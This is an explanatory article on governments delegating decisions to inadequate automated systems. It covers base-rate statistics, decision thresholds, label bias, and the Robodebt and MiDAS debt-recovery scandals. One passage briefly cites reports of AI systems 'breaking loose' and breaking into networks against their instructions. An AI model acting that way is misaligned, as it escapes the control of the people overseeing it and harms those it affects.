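# Artificial stupidity: handing government decisions to inadequate AI systems

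## What does "artificial stupidity" mean in government decisions?

Governments use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who receives benefits, who owes the state money and whom the armed forces attack. "Artificial stupidity" is an informal name for the danger that such a system is not good enough for the decision officials hand to it. Even a simple system with no hostile aims can cause harm if it is wrong about someone and the people using it act as though it were right.

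The phrase has an older meaning in computing, where it refers to errors that programmers put in on purpose. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced what people now call the Turing test. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by asking it to do a few sums, since it would never get one wrong. He replied that the machine could make mistakes deliberately. In a sample exchange in the paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is 100 too low.

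In its older sense, artificial stupidity means errors that programmers add on purpose. The winner of the first Loebner Prize, a 1991 contest for programs that imitate human conversation, made deliberate typing errors. *The Economist* called this artificial stupidity, and asked in an editorial, "Who needs a computer that can't type?" Game designers do something similar when they weaken a computer opponent so that a person has a chance of winning. In the newer sense of the phrase, the errors are unintentional and often go undiscovered until someone gets hurt.

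The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave the newer sense its best-known wording in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). Domingos wrote that people fear computers will get too smart and take over the world, when the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." The book looks forward to far more capable learning machines, so the complaint is about weak machines, not machines in general.

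Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender are less hopeful about the cure. In an October 2026 op-ed in the *Guardian*, they argued that unreliable AI deserves more attention than superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In an interview that month, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that company leaders advertise all-knowing machines "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems" and lobby to regulate themselves to escape liability under existing law. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender objected to talk of "runaway" models because it shifts blame from a company to its product. The essay also played down AI's results in mathematics; that part is now out of date, but the argument about blame does not depend on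 it.

Other writers who share this distrust reach different conclusions. Coulter (2026), in *The Secret's Out*, used "artificial stupidity" as a jibe, arguing that AI is a long way from being able to exterminate anyone. Higdon (2026), in *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart*, took reports of AI systems "breaking loose" as evidence that they cannot follow basic instructions. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded from similar reports that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. Higdon and Futrelle could both be right, because software that can break into a computer network but cannot follow its instructions is worrying for both reasons.

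Leigh Phillips argued along these lines in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), criticizing a habit on the political left of dismissing alarm about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating its products' power. The two worries may even reinforce each other. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic blamed overstated claims about AI for its spread into war and health care, and for new users' readiness to accept wrong output. "Stupidity" here is therefore best judged by how well a system can do a particular job. A model that can do research mathematics may still be unable to tell whether a claimant lied if the records don't contain the answer.

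### Four kinds of system

Much of the public argument about AI groups together programs that have little in common. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traced the term "artificial intelligence" to a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956, and argued that it was a marketing label even then. It now covers software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, translates, matches photographs of faces and writes text. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, surveyed the systems that armed forces use and found that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. They want researchers and policy-makers to name the system they mean. Four kinds of system matter for government decisions.

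*Fixed rules* are instructions that people write out in advance. For example, a benefits program may have a rule that cuts a payment whenever declared income passes a set limit. Anyone with access to the rule can work out by hand what it will do. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for everyone it covers.

*Risk scores* are numbers that a statistical model assigns to people or cases, which an agency uses to choose whom to investigate or target. A tax office might score every return by how closely it resembles past returns that turned out to be fraudulent. The pattern is derived from old cases rather than written down beforehand, so it also reflects any bias in how the agency picked those cases.

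*Image recognition* software labels what a camera or sensor has picked up. It can mark vehicles in drone video or match a face in a crowd to a photograph on file. Wood and colleagues report that the company Clearview AI offered its face-matching service to Ukraine. Clearview says it has gathered 10 billion images, but Wood and colleagues say it remains unclear how reliable the matching is.

*Language models*, the systems behind chatbots, produce text by continuing patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. An official might use one to summarise a case file or draft an intelligence briefing. The text tends to be fluent whether or not it is well founded, so readers cannot rely on sloppy writing to spot a careless report, as they often can when a person wrote it.

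Large products combine these kinds. MetaConstellation, a platform from the data company Palantir, uses image recognition to track objects and language software to read intercepted messages and social media posts. By Palantir's account, it also sends alerts when conditions set by the user are met, and answers questions typed in plain English. An error in one part can reach the user through another, so blaming a failure on "the AI" would not identify which part caused it.

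Some of the most notorious cases involved no AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by spreading their yearly income evenly over fortnights, used simple arithmetic. Critics are wrong to cite such cases as evidence of the limits of machine learning. The cases are relevant here because officials let the output settle the matter for very large numbers of people and put the burden of proving it wrong on those people, and officials are tempted to do the same with more sophisticated software.

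### Informing, recommending and deciding

Wood and colleagues set aside the details of deployment to keep their survey manageable, but they grant that context usually matters more than the system itself in determining whether a use is permissible. The most important part of that context is the system's role.

A system *informs* when it supplies material, such as a claimant's employment history or a map of vehicles in a valley, and leaves the choice open. It *recommends* when it proposes a particular action, such as investigating a claimant or striking a building. It *decides* when its output takes effect without further human action, as when software stops a payment overnight. Software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides is a decision-support system. Wood and colleagues date these systems to the 1970s, when they were mostly hand-built decision trees, which use a branching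 series of questions to reach an answer.

The three roles are distinct on an organisation chart, but they blur in practice because of workload, procedure and blame. Suppose an officer receives 100 flagged claims a day. An eight-hour day without breaks leaves 4.8 minutes to open each file, work out why the system flagged it and perhaps telephone someone. Suppose also that rejecting a flag takes a written reason and a supervisor's signature, while accepting it takes one click. The officer has to answer for rejecting a flag if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, but the system gets the blame if the officer accepts a flag on an honest claimant. Under these conditions the system's recommendation becomes the decision, although no one has changed the software or the law. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes the officer even more likely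 to accept the flag.

"Delegation" here means letting a system's output settle a decision, either formally or because nobody effectively checks it. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a well-known example. According to Bhardwaj's *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, a risk-scoring system flagged families as likely fraudsters, and its assessments then fed automated operations that ordered repayments and drove innocent households into financial ruin. Such a score can at most justify looking at a family's file.

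An AI system can influence government decisions even when it only supplies information. Hayes (2026), in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, retold a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI tool to assess a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The tool indicated that the ship was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst accepted this false finding and used an AI tool again to turn it into a credible-looking report, which went to military officials, who launched aircraft. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, reproduced the CNN reporter's summary, which described an attempt to intercept the ship and said that the episode "almost started a war". CNN relied on unnamed sources, so the details may change. If they are correct, no machine ordered or even recommended a military operation, but the tool supplied a supposed fact that left officers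 little to deliberate about. The officers may also have had less reason to be suspicious than if a computer had openly proposed an interception, because the report looked like ordinary intelligence work.

### Where the errors come from

A system can be inadequate because it applies *a wrong rule or wrong data*. The program follows its instructions, but the instructions misstate the law, or the records describe somebody else or a job that ended last year. Robodebt had a fault of this type, which a more powerful computer would not have corrected. Such faults have to be fixed by whoever writes the rules or keeps the records, often a legal department or another agency rather than the people who run the software.

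*Weak prediction* is a different problem. The rule may be lawful and the records accurate, but the records don't contain enough information to tell one person from another. Two families may have the same income, the same number of children and the same late paperwork, though only one is cheating. A model with only this information must give them the same score. Better statistical methods can reduce errors only until they have used all the information in the data. When few people in the population are guilty, even a model that is right most of the time can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

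The ship report is a case of *invented or misread content*, in which the system puts something false into the record. A language model may state a plausible falsehood, which engineers call a hallucination, or an image recognition system may label a farm vehicle as a military one. Unlike a weak prediction, such an error can occur even when the truth is readily available, and someone may catch it by checking the original document or photograph rather than the system's summary of it.

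These sources do not correspond one-to-one with the four kinds of system. A language model can accurately summarise a file that is out of date. A risk score can be based on false entries that an image recognition program made earlier. In the ship case, the invented finding explains only part of what happened. An analyst passed it on and officers acted on it, and either the analyst or the officers could have stopped the error.

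### Good enough for what?

A system is inadequate when its errors are too frequent, too harmful or too hard to correct for the decision it is used for, so no error rate makes a system adequate in general. A rough measure is the number of decisions multiplied by the share that are wrong, the harm that one error does, and the share of errors that nobody corrects in time.

Whether a program is adequate depends on how much harm its errors do, as well as how often it makes them. Suppose one program sorts 100,000 letters among a ministry's departments and sends 5 percent to the wrong place. Clerks forward nearly all of those 5,000 letters within days. Another program reviews 100,000 benefit payments and wrongly stops 1 percent, leaving 1,000 households without income. If half of those households cannot get the payment back before the rent is due, 500 of them suffer a harm that a later refund may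 not undo. Only the letter sorter is adequate, even though its error rate is five times as high.

The means of correcting a decision deserve as much scrutiny as its accuracy. An appeal works only if the person learns of the decision, finds out what it was based on, and reaches an official with the power to change it in time to help. Someone who receives a wrongful debt notice may be able to do this, at least in principle. A person killed by an air strike cannot appeal, so targeting errors have to be corrected before the strike.

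Chatham House, the London policy institute, took a stricter position in 2023. It argued that weighing risk against benefit is misleading because the efficiency an agency gains from a fraud-detection algorithm is "in no way comparable" to the harm of a wrongful accusation. Where there is evidence that a technology will raise the risks to some group, it wanted further study before any real-world use or testing. The warning about scale is sound, since savings across a whole budget can hide the ruin of a few hundred families, particularly when those families have little political influence. But rejecting such weighing as a general rule goes too far. An agency that declines to use a system still makes decisions, and slow or mistaken decisions by staff also leave people without money. Agencies therefore can't avoid some weighing of risk against benefit, and they should state openly who bears the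 errors.

The institute's remarks on what AI could not yet do are out of date. It also observed that systems often perform worse in use than in testing, which points to a lasting problem called distribution shift. This occurs when an agency uses a system in conditions that differ from those in which developers built or tested it. For example, people's incomes become less regular, or an army moves its equipment into a city. Changes in the services around a system matter too. A benefits program that was good enough when a staffed office answered appeals within a week may stop being good enough when the office closes, even if the program's code stays the same.

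## Why can a mostly accurate system be wrong about most of the people it flags?

Honest claimants usually far outnumber fraudsters. A system that flags only a small share of honest claimants can therefore flag more honest claimants than fraudsters, even if it catches nearly every fraudster.

A yes-or-no check can fail in two ways. A *false positive* is a person wrongly flagged, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraudster. A *false negative* is a fraudster the system misses. *Sensitivity* is the share of fraudsters that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of honest people that it leaves alone. An official reviewing a flagged case needs to know the *precision*, which is the share of flagged people who are fraudsters. Precision depends on sensitivity, specificity and the *base rate*, the share of the whole population that commits fraud.

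### Rare offences

Suppose 1,000,000 people claim a benefit and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, claim it fraudulently. A system with 90 percent sensitivity flags 18,000 of the fraudsters and misses 2,000. If its specificity is also 90 percent, it clears 882,000 of the 980,000 honest claimants and flags the other 98,000. Only 18,000 of the 116,000 people flagged are fraudsters, a precision of about 15.5 percent, even though the system sorted 900,000 of the 1,000,000 people correctly.

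The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and t for specificity. Flagged fraudsters make up s × b of the population, and flagged honest people make up (1 − t) × (1 − b). Dividing the flagged fraudsters by everyone flagged gives:

precision = (s × b) / [(s × b) + (1 − t) × (1 − b)]

In the example this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098). If 20 percent of claimants were fraudsters instead, the same system would look much better:

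| | 2 percent fraudulent | 20 percent fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| Honest people flagged | 98,000 | 80,000 |
| Fraudsters missed | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Precision | 15.5 percent | 69.2 percent |
| Correct results overall | 90 percent | 90 percent |

With these error rates, precision exceeds 50 percent only when more than 10 percent of claimants are fraudsters. For an agency facing 2 percent fraud to reach 90 percent precision and still catch 18,000 fraudsters, it could flag only 2,000 honest people, which would require a specificity of 99.8 percent.

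A tool that works well in one place can therefore do badly in another. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American judges use when deciding whom to detain before trial. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that the tool is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. But in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The risk thresholds were badly wrong there, so courts detained too many people.

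An agency that knows both base rates can correct its scores. Elkan (2001) proved a formula for this in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't). The agency multiplies the person's old odds by the odds of fraud in the new population and divides by the odds of fraud in the old one. A claimant with a 50 percent chance of being a fraudster where the base rate is 20 percent has about a 7.5 percent chance where it is 2 percent. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that fraudsters look the same on paper in both populations, and so do honest people.

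### When is a flag enough to act on?

How high the probability of guilt has to be depends on what the agency means to do. Write p for that probability, C for the cost of acting against an innocent person and M for the cost of missing a guilty one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice only if (1 − p) × C is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

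p > C / (C + M)

If a wrongful action is nine times as bad as a miss, the agency should act only when it is more than 90 percent sure. The formula doesn't supply C and M, so somebody has to judge how bad it is to leave an honest family without rent money, and that is a political decision even if a programmer makes it.

In the 2 percent example, the average flagged claimant has a 15.5 percent chance of being a fraudster. That may be enough to justify a telephone call. If missing a fraud is 20 times as bad as making a needless call, the threshold for calling is 1/21, or just under 5 percent. But if wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold for stopping it is 90 percent. For an air strike, the harm of a mistake includes the deaths of people who did nothing. Officers who consider such a death 99 times as bad as missing a fighter need to be 99 percent sure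 that the target is a fighter.

A call is also a second check. Suppose it too has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of the system's. It would correctly confirm 16,200 fraudsters and wrongly identify 9,800 honest people as fraudsters, which raises precision to 62 percent. A third independent check of the same quality would raise precision to about 94 percent, but by then the agency would have missed more than a quarter of the fraudsters. If the later checks use the same faulty records as the system, they may add almost nothing.

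Scores that rank cases well may not be true probabilities. Elkan points out that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple type of statistical model, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in roughly the right order. Such a ranking is enough for deciding whom to telephone first, but stopping payments at a score of 90 percent is defensible only if about nine in ten people with that score really are fraudsters. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, compared the formula with cut-offs chosen by trial on past data, and the trial method led to clearly lower costs on nine of 12 data sets. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a prediction about an individual can be very uncertain. Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, warn that high average accuracy can hide this uncertainty about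 a particular patient.

The threshold also does not determine how many guilty people a system misses for each innocent person it wrongs. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer, and many people take this to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 percent certain. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) shows that such a threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Suppose an agency using this threshold acts against 1,000 people who each have a 95 percent chance of being guilty, and so wrongs about 50. If it leaves alone 10,000 people with a 5 percent chance each, it misses about 500 guilty people, a ratio of ten to one. If it leaves alone 100,000 such people under the same threshold, the ratio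 is a hundred to one.

### The same mistake a thousand times

An overall error rate does not show whether the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants do seasonal work, and a rule wrongly treats their pay as undeclared income. If the rule makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 1 percent overall and 100 percent among seasonal workers.

Suppose ten officers split the seasonal workers equally and one makes the same mistake. It harms 100 people instead of 1,000. The other nine decide similar cases differently, so a supervisor or an appeal body can notice the inconsistency. A claimant who applies again may also reach a different officer, whereas the rule or a risk score would repeat the mistake.

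This uniformity has an advantage, because an agency can correct all 1,000 cases by correcting one rule. Human errors can be uniform too. Officers who share a prejudice or work from the same bad manual will make the same mistakes, and the cause may be harder to find.

### What the labels record

To build a risk score, developers need past cases, each marked with the right answer (its *label*). Official records rarely contain the right answer. They show whom the authorities investigated, arrested or convicted, and developers use this as a stand-in for who did wrong.

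Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, 200 of them fraudsters. An agency investigates a random 10% of claimants in the first district and a random 40% in the second. If every investigation is correct, the agency will record about 20 fraudsters in the first district and 80 in the second. If developers treat everyone else as honest, a model based on these records will rate the second district as four times as risky, although fraud is equally common in both. Testing the model on more of the agency's records won't reveal the mistake, and the model may even score well, because those records have the same bias.

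Wang and colleagues found stand-ins of this kind in all eight systems they examined closely. COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, is supposed to measure the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, but it predicts rearrest within two years or failure to appear in court. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can therefore make their residents look more dangerous. Optum's ImpactPro was supposed to identify patients with high medical needs, but it predicted health care costs, which understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat this as a question of validity, the social scientist's term for whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to. They want agencies to settle that question before building anything.

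Bad labels make it just as hard to judge human officials. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) argues that someone who believes no right answer can be defined shouldn't evaluate decisions by any method. A critic who rejects a fraud score because nobody knows who the fraudsters are can't also claim that caseworkers are better at finding them.

### Ninety percent of what?

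"90 percent accurate" can mean that 90 percent of all results are correct, that the system catches 90 percent of the guilty, that it clears 90 percent of the innocent, or that 90 percent of the people it flags are guilty. In the 2 percent example, the first three are true and the last is far from true. Overall accuracy can be especially misleading, because a program that never flagged anyone in that population would be 98 percent accurate and catch no fraud.

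One early prediction tool was much less accurate about the people it flagged than about those it didn't. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess rated prisoners in Illinois on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had held a job, scoring each factor 0 or 1 and adding up the scores. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that the method was right about 86 percent of the men it marked as unlikely to violate parole, but only 51 percent of those it marked as likely to. A parole board that heard only the first figure might have kept many men in prison based on predictions that were wrong about half the time.

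Vendors often quote another measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so precision can't be worked out from it alone. It can also fall once a tool is in use. Epic, an American health technology company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicted sepsis, but according to Wang and colleagues, a 2021 study measured 0.63. The 10 percent error rate that journalists reported for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on which people the testers counted.

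### Should governments predict individual behaviour at all?

*Against Predictive Optimization* is the main published argument that these problems have causes beyond poor implementation. Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This excludes hand-written eligibility rules, and therefore Robodebt. Software that estimates whether someone is currently committing fraud fits the definition only loosely, though much of the criticism still applies.

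Researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. They checked each one against seven objections, including bad labels and distribution shift, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight. Some of that evidence is thin. All seven findings for Velogica, a life insurance score, are partial, which can mean the evidence comes from a similar product or from the researchers' own reasoning.

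A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and this is the objection that matters most for policy. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring would help only the first. A decision can also change the predicted outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

Another objection is that people's futures are hard to predict with any method. COMPAS had access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but a simple model using two did nearly as well, and so did people with little or no experience of criminal justice. It is also hard to be fair to groups that offend at different rates. By Bayes' rule, if 2 percent of one group and 20 percent of another commit an offence, a system with equal error rates for both can have a precision of 15.5 percent for the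 first group and 69.2 percent for the second. Making the precision equal would make the error rates unequal. Wang and colleagues also argue that proper appeals use up much of the money that automation saves, and that people learn to game whatever the system measures.

They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show why a system is acceptable before anyone uses it. They make exceptions for trivial uses such as travel advertising, and possibly for cases where every alternative is worse. Where resources are scarce, they suggest allocating them by simple categories or by a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Aid can also go to larger units, such as neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model in which choosing individuals works better than choosing these units only if inequality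 between the units is low and the budget is high.

Recht quotes Wang and colleagues and offers a partial reply. Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system, and thought a formula could be fairer than the people it would replace. Recht builds on the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict at least as well as expert judgement. If an official and a formula have the same data, choose from the same short list of outcomes and are judged on their average success, the formula wins almost by definition, because the best prediction for people with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. This greatly weakens the complaint that people are unpredictable, since an official reading the same file can't predict them either. But Recht also calls the contest "a rigged game", because it assumes that the future resembles the past and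 leaves out whatever doesn't fit into the data.

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, they calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each produced large benefits at no net cost to the government. They took this as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for wider use.

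The best evidence against a blanket presumption comes from child protection, one of the fields that Wang and colleagues criticised. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care. Children in that group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Foster care is a questionable measure of maltreatment because social workers influence who goes there, but the researchers avoided that problem by judging the results on hospital records.

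The trial took place in a single county, and workers could ignore the score. They did not follow it mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that letting the score decide alone would probably have produced worse results. Their findings support giving officials a risk score as one more piece of information, which is very different from delegating the decision to it. Wang and colleagues want developers to justify their systems with this kind of evidence, but few of the systems already in use have anything comparable.

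## What happened when computers were told to find debts and fraud?

Australia and the American state of Michigan both built software to recover money from benefit claimants who had under-reported their earnings. Both systems compared two sets of records, treated a mismatch as evidence against the claimant and left the claimant to prove otherwise. Neither used a statistical model to predict anyone's behaviour. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019. In Michigan, the MiDAS system produced tens of thousands of fraud findings between 2013 and 2015 that the state later reversed.

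### How averaging turned lawful payments into debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink. The tax office had a coarser record of what each employer had paid a person, often as one total for the whole financial year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared for each one. The department then asked people to explain any gap and demanded repayment from those who failed to.

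Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. The worker claims benefits only while unemployed and truthfully reports no income. Assume a simplified version of the real rules, in which the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. The year's pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights. At that income the benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200), or A$200.

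| Each fortnight of unemployment | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit received | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,200. The department also added a 10 percent penalty to debts, which would bring the total to A$5,720.

A second worker might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed the full benefit in 13 of those fortnights and declared no income. This worker would have received A$5,200 too much. Both workers would have the same annual total on their tax records and the same declarations, so nobody could distinguish them from those figures. Payslips would have distinguished them, and exact employment dates would also have cleared the honest worker. The system used the dates that employers supplied, but employers only had to tell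 the tax office the financial year.

In 2017, Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### Taking the officers out

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, described the older practice in its 2023 report, quoted at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officers treated a discrepancy as a reason to open a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances,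 often after the person had agreed that it was accurate.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers used to review in a year. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Robodebt's savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

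The expansion also made the scheme less likely to find real debts. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. Large overpayments were rarer in the remaining files, so a smaller share of the debts it flagged would have been real even with a sound method.

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Claimants now needed evidence that they did not owe a debt, where previously officers had needed evidence that they did. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Some people who logged on confirmed the annual earnings figure because it was correct, without being warned that the system would spread it over fortnights in which they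 had not worked.

When people didn't reply to its letters, the department treated them as having failed to disprove the debt, even though only about 40 percent of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. A missing reply is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. If 60 percent of both groups stay silent, silence doesn't change the odds that someone owes money. Many of the letters went to people who had left the benefits system years before and might have moved. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had put through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even people who suspected a mistake had trouble finding it.

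### Five years of legal warnings

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, before the scheme began, its in-house lawyers pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that the two departments should work on the legislative changes.

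The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped from the plan. A change in the law would have had to retrospectively rewrite what people had been entitled to years earlier, and the Commission was certain that it would have met opposition in parliament.

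In early 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme. The Department of Social Services produced a new opinion from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", with no statute or case to support it. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said that the scheme had since changed to let people correct their income figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always included that opportunity. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging and reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report in response to critics for years afterwards.

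People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other claimants could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but that department never asked for a final version.

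The department tried the same approach in the Federal Court. After a claimant named Masterton sued, government lawyers warned in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis in that case. The department recalculated the debt to zero and hoped the case would end, rather than defend averaging and get a ruling on it.

Deanna Amato's case ended the practice. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department had claimed A$2,754 from Amato after sending letters to an old address. Amato found out only when the government seized a tax refund of A$1,709, InnovationAus reported. Centrelink cancelled the debt before the hearing, but Amato's lawyers continued the case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income over the same period. The government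 conceded the case in November. According to court orders quoted by Information Age, the conclusion that Amato owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme. It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, and promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. A class action brought a further A$112 million in compensation.

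The Royal Commission's hearings then exposed how officials had misled investigators, and the class action's lawyers appealed, arguing that the settlement was too small. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved that sum on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The agency, which took over the department's work, said the claimants' lawyers expected to make standard payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

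SBS also reported that the total cost to the government was more than A$2.4 billion. The figure appears to include the cancelled and refunded debts, and if so, most of it is money the government had no right to collect. Refunds could not make up for every loss. The judge thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in a sealed chapter it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate, as Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, but later reversed the decision. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the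 Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because criminal courts cannot use key admissions from its investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

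### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on a similar assumption about wages, but used it to find people guilty of fraud. Its US$47 million system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. It also searched six years of old claims.

MiDAS compared claimants' files with employers' records. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported them weekly, so the system spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. According to a 2018 federal court opinion, available from vLex, this "income-spreading" formula was applied even to people who had truthfully reported no income in some weeks.

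Suppose someone earns US$1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims US$300 a week in benefits for the other seven. Averaging the US$7,800 in wages over the whole quarter gives US$600 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden US$600 in each of the seven weeks.

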